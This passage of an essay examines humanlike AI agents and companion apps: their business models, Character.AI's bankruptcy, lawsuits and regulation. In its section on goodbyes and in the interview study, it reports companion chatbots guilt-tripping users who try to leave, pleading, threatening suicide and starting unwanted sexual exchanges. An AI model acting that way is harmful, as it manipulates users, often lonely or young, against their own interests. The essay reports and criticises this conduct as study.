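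Companies that sell AI agents to businesses hardly mention personality. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for customer service and internal work, it wrote that the challenge was making agents "reliable enough to do high-value work". It promised approved actions, access to company systems and a way to pass on difficult cases. Sellers usually advertise what they think buyers want, so this sales pitch suggests that business buyers care much more about other things than personality. It doesn't show that they want a colder assistant.

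*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to direct evidence. It draws on seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, held in October and November 2023. One participant, a user experience worker, described pressure from "higher ups" to follow their assumptions about humanlike AI. Her company's research had found that users liked being able to ask for things in ordinary language but had no real "thirst for humanlikeness" in the system's answers.

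Microsoft's Answer Wizard let people type questions in their own words, and it worked well until the company made an animated paperclip its interface. A language model understands ordinary requests far better than the Wizard did, and that may be most of the reason people like it.

An engineer in the study had received a wrong command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run. He thought that accuracy mattered far more than sounding human, and that sounding human was misleading. Others complained that they had no guidelines, and one asked, "how can you even define what it is to be human?"

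Only four of the 30 trained models themselves, and the discussions took place three years ago, so the study describes companies adopting AI better than the laboratories that make it. OpenAI faced a different pressure in 2025, when user figures supported a more effusive assistant but specialists in tone had doubts. Users seem to favour different things depending on whether a company asks them what they need or counts how often they return.

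### Dots and Muse

On this evidence, an AI agent for office work ought to be plain, but OpenAI did the opposite with Dots, the personal agents it launched on 29 September 2026. Each Dot looks like a colourful, fuzzy creature, and users can name it. It has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. A Dot keeps working after its user closes the chat. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among its jobs.

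Reviewers disagreed about Dots. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, was "sort of confused" by the emphasis on cuteness and thought Dots resembled Mico more than Muse, Meta's rival agent. The Spanish marketing magazine Reason Why (2026), in *OpenAI responde a Muse con Dots*, thought Dots was similar to Muse because both use lovable characters that people can customise. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, named his Dot Puck and within days was using it more and more.

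Both companies have good reasons to try a character. Letting software send emails and spend money is new to most people, much as using a cash machine was in 1974, and characters have tended to appear when machines take on unfamiliar jobs. The character also takes up little of users' time, because a Dot does most of its work while they are doing something else, whereas Mico appeared while people were talking to Copilot.

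The name also has a practical use. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, where people send messages to colleagues by name. An agent in a list of colleagues needs a name, just as a kitchen speaker needs a wake word, though this need doesn't explain the fur.

The fur may lead users to expect less than they would from a butler. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, people were more satisfied with an assistant described as a toddler than with one that gave the same help but was described as a professional. But looking harmless is a doubtful advantage for software that can act on people's accounts, and Reason Why points out that these agents are becoming adorable just as they gain more autonomy. Dots do ask for approval before sensitive actions, which protects users better than a face that changes how wary they are.

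It is too early to tell whether people want the characters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Those people were trying an agent that came with a character, so the figure doesn't show whether they wanted the character itself. OpenAI sold Dots only on its more expensive plans until 2 December, when it opened them to people paying $20 a month.

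Dots could eventually provide a fairer test of demand for characters than Clippy did, because the agent does the same work whichever appearance users choose. According to Siegler, they can replace the furry face with a colourful letter O, which he still found cute, or with a "Pet" carried over from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Even that tool for programmers had a mascot, presumably because a pet in the corner of the screen doesn't affect the code. If OpenAI published how many experienced users still had the face after a year, that figure would be better evidence of demand for characters than the number of sign-ups.

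## Does selling companionship reward humanlike design?

A Dot can book flights just as well without its furry face, but a companion app has little to offer without its character, so its maker has far more reason to keep the character. That character doesn't guarantee a profit, though. Some of Jibo's owners thought of the robot as family, and the company behind it still closed.

### From SmarterChild to Ani

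The chatbot SmarterChild appeared in 2001 on AOL Instant Messenger, an online chat service. ActiveBuddy designed it to look up things such as film times and the weather, but many people teased it, insulted it or chatted to it for fun. ActiveBuddy claimed about 30 million users. Microsoft bought the company in 2006 and later closed SmarterChild.

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with the persona of a teenage girl. Its designers judged it mainly by how many exchanges a conversation lasted. By Microsoft's own count, conversations averaged 23 exchanges, and XiaoIce had 660 million users in its first four years. Bank of America's Erica, whose exchanges are brief, would score poorly on conversation length.

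Replika followed in 2017 and gives each user a single companion, who can be a friend, a partner or a mentor. Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, lets people create characters and talk to the millions that others have made. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added companions to its Grok app. The best known is Ani, an anime character who grows more flirtatious as users raise an affection score. Figures for Grok as a whole don't show how many people use Ani.

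The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to counts cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Only 33% had used one for social purposes such as friendship, romance or practising conversation, so the larger figures overstate how many teenagers wanted a companion.

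### Two hours a day, at a loss

The best figures on what a companion app earns come from Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. They are the company's own, but its chief executive swore to them in court. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged 120 minutes a day on it. A year earlier the company claimed 70 to 80 minutes. People may have become keener, but the company had also barred under-18s from open-ended chat in between, and the filing doesn't date the 120-minute figure.

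Very few products in this history have held people's attention for that long, and Character.AI still lost $8–9 million a month. Computing took 45% of its costs. If that share applied in August 2026, the month's accounts looked roughly like this:

| August 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Advertising | 2.5 |
| Computing | 6.0 to 6.4 |
| All other costs | 7.3 to 7.9 |
| Operating loss | 8 to 9 |

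Computing alone cost more than the app brought in. This fits Character.ai's statement in its bankruptcy filings that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the chief executive put the legal and regulatory trouble first.

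Character.AI earned about 44 cents per monthly user in August. ByteDance's Maoxiang, a Chinese rival, seems to earn about as much per user, though its users spend far less time on it. Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026) cites estimates from the market researcher Sensor Tower that Maoxiang has taken in more than $22 million through iPhone purchases since March 2024. Maoxiang had one to two million users in most of those 31 months, so it earned between 35 and 71 cents per user per month, not counting Android or advertising. Its users average 14.8 minutes a day.

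Maoxiang appears to bring in several times as much revenue per minute as Character.AI did, although the two apps' figures cover different periods and may define users differently. In the first quarter of 2026, it had more revenue on Chinese iPhones than any other generative AI app, including ByteDance's own general-purpose assistant Doubao, which has more than 200 million daily users. So a character can attract paying customers. However, Huxiu gives no profit figure for Maoxiang, and ByteDance can afford to lose money on it.

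### Subscriptions, adverts and cat food

A companion's computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. That makes a talkative user worth more or less to the company depending on how it charges. In this made-up example an hour of chat costs 2 cents in computing:

| Monthly gain or loss on one user | Talks 10 minutes a day | Talks 2 hours a day |
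|---|---|---|
| Pays a $10 subscription | +$9.90 | +$8.80 |
| Free, adverts earn 1 cent an hour | −$0.05 | −$0.60 |
| Free, adverts earn 3 cents an hour | +$0.05 | +$0.60 |

A company that sells subscriptions profits most, as a gym does, from customers who keep paying but rarely use the service. It benefits from attachment that lasts for months, and therefore from features that make a companion hard to replace, such as shared memories. It earns nothing directly when a user stays up until two in the morning talking to a companion, though that user may be less likely to cancel.

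Advertising is profitable only if the adverts shown during an hour of chat earn more than that hour costs to provide. Character.AI seems to have fallen short, since its adverts brought in only about 40% of what it spent on computing. Subscribers were supposed to make up the difference. In the example, one talkative subscriber covers the losses on about 15 equally talkative free users. If Character.AI's subscribers paid about $10 each, it had roughly 280,000 of them, or one for every 42 free users.

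Computing usually gets cheaper, and this could make the incentive worse for users. Once an hour of adverts earns more than an hour of chat costs, each extra hour adds to profit. A company that has been losing money on its most devoted users then has a reason to want more of them.

Selling extras, by contrast, rewards companies for creating moments when users want something badly enough to pay for it. Maoxiang sells a virtual currency called "cat food" at one yuan (about 14 cents) for 100 units, along with story chapters and a 25-yuan monthly subscription. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. Each payment is tiny and comes in the middle of a story, much as in a mobile game.

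The apps' designs broadly follow how they make money. Rauh and colleagues studied five popular apps, first as free users and then as subscribers, with two researchers independently recording their observations. Replika shows its companion living in a room, with a diary that suggests it has been busy while the app was closed. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advert whenever someone opens a chat, and a pop-up suggests similar characters when they close it. The company earns money when people start many chats, so it has little reason to care which character they talk to. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games. All five apps were highly humanlike and contained *dark patterns*, interfaces that benefit the maker at the user's expense.

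### "You're leaving already?"

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that companion apps have sessions as long as those of video games but lose many of their users in the long run. So the novelty effect applies even to products sold for their charm, and companies have reason to try to keep their users. The researchers studied users' goodbyes, a moment when companies might try to keep them. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% included a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

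They had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two coders judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
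| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave. Including it lowers the average from 37% to 31%.

Next, 1,161 adults each talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones copied from the real apps. People could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a plain farewell with a slightly cooler tone, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

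| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the real apps | How long people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Complains that it's too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
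| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

All five kept people talking for longer, but not because they were enjoying it. The hint made people curious, and several of the others made them angry enough to answer back. Three-quarters of the people whose later messages the researchers examined said again that they wanted to leave. Over 40% were polite about it, and one told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Nass and Reeves found that people are polite to computers, and here that politeness gives a company a way to keep people who are trying to leave.

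Hinting that there is more to say is the most worrying tactic, because it kept people longest without making them any keener to quit. A company that tested different farewells and kept the most effective would soon settle on it. Yet it made up only about a sixth of the manipulative replies in the real apps, while pleas and imaginary arm-grabbing, which put people off, made up a third. This suggests that most of these companies hadn't tuned their farewells at all. Users create many of the characters, and a language model trained on romantic fiction may beg someone to stay without being told to. The audit recorded the apps' replies, but it can't establish whether anyone intended them.

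The extra time was also short. The best tactic added 82 seconds, about 1% of two hours of daily use. But these people had met Jessie 15 minutes earlier and had no relationship to lose.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their conversations. Their companions claimed to need care, coaxed them into talking for longer and sometimes began sexual exchanges they didn't want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. This behaviour goes well beyond awkward goodbyes, but a study of 16 volunteers, mostly found on social media, can't show how common it is.

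### Replika changes its customers' partners

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. That month the company blocked erotic role-play, which it had promoted as a paid feature. Companions that had been affectionate the day before now changed the subject. Many users said their companions had been "lobotomised", and moderators of a Replika forum posted details of suicide-prevention services. De Freitas and colleagues describe the reactions as grief-like.

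In late March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February, but not for newer customers. In the terms used earlier, it *removed* the feature for everyone and *returned* it to some. Newer customers had never known the old companion, so the company could change the persona for them with little risk of upsetting them. OpenAI had a somewhat similar option when it brought GPT-4o back for paying users only.

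No public figures show how many subscribers cancelled, so the financial cost to Replika is unknown, but the company's quick retreat suggests that it expected the cost to be high. Microsoft's customers still had a word processor after Clippy was switched off. Replika's customers had paid for a particular personality, so they felt the change more as a serious personal loss than as a software update.

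That attachment rewards companies for humanlike design, but it also makes the design hard to change. If a company discovers that its companion is too clingy, or too sexual for some of its audience, correcting the problem will hurt its best customers.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

There is evidence that companions help people, at least for a while. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and others, talking to a companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. In one of these experiments, people talked to a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3%, or about 30 students, said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, but those students deserve as much attention as the cases in the lawsuits.

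Longer trials are less encouraging. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was. It found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

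These results can all be true, because a conversation can make somebody feel better this evening without making them less lonely next month. But neither of the longer trials tested a companion that people had chosen, and a person who picks a character they love might benefit more than a volunteer who is assigned a chatbot.

Whether a companion chatbot helps someone depends largely on what it replaces. Two hours with a chatbot may be a small improvement on an evening alone with the television, but it is probably a loss if the person would otherwise have rung a friend. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people. The effect probably differs a good deal between a housebound widower and a shy 15-year-old who has yet to learn how friendships work.

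*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes three forms of dependence: escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and endless questioning in pursuit of knowledge. Only the second clearly depends on the chatbot seeming to care about its user. The paper describes this attachment as a loop in which the companion's constant presence makes people rely on it emotionally, and that reliance keeps them coming back. Someone hooked on role-play may be more like a reader who can't put down a fantasy series, so making the character less affectionate might not help them.

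Adults spend money and time on many things that don't improve their health, and their enjoyment has some value. The strongest reason for treating companions differently from novels is that companions can plead with users to keep talking at bedtime. This is a stronger argument against behavior like this than for banning companions that adults like. Flourish's record suggests that a company can drop such behavior and still offer a companion.

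### When a friendly manner becomes a legal risk

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. That October she sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) argued that companies had given chatbots "anthropomorphic mannerisms", constant validation and a detailed memory in order to hook children. Three more complaints followed in one week of September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

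These lawsuits challenge humanlike design itself. American law has generally protected websites from responsibility for what their users post, but the plaintiffs argue that a product's design can cause harm, according to JD Supra's *Social Links*. On that theory, the warmth and memory that make a companion worth paying for are also evidence against its maker. Character.AI replied that its users have a constitutional right to receive the chatbots' messages. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) reports that the company asked to appeal on that question after a judge allowed Garcia's case to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so those cases won't decide the constitutional question. Kentucky has also sued, and its attorney general alleges that the characters, some of them from *Bluey*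 and *Sesame Street*, put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

Character.AI phased out open-ended chat for under-18s in the autumn of 2025, starting with a two-hour daily limit that it lowered over the following weeks. According to Fortune (2025), the company said that questions from regulators were part of the reason. The US Federal Trade Commission had just ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how their chatbots affect children. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they came when Character.AI needed investors, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. The ban probably cost the company less than it might have, because monthly advertising revenue was five times higher in August 2026 than in July 2025.

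California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts ordinary customer-service bots, so it should not apply to Bank of America's Erica. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. At 44 cents per user a month, Character.AI would have needed a year's revenue from about 190 users to pay $1,000 for one violation.

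China's interim measures on humanlike AI services forbid companies to induce addiction or to offer minors virtual intimate relationships, according to Huxiu. These rules go further than California's, which mostly require warnings and safeguards and leave the business model alone. A ban on inducing addiction could restrict the business model, but it will be hard to enforce because regulators must determine whether a user is unable to stop or just doesn't want to.

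Law has so far changed who may talk to these characters more than the characters themselves. It has also made users' attachment a new burden for companies, which must protect what people tell their companions. Character.AI agreed in December 2026 to sell its app to Smirks and Pangs. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general have objected over the chat histories of about 21 million American accounts, including more than two million belonging to minors. The company replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer, and that adults' histories must go with the app so that those users can keep their characters. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

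The winning bid was worth just over $32 million, for a company that investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023. The bid works out to less than $3 per monthly user of the app. Disney bid another $20 million to license some of the technology, but not the app or the chat histories.
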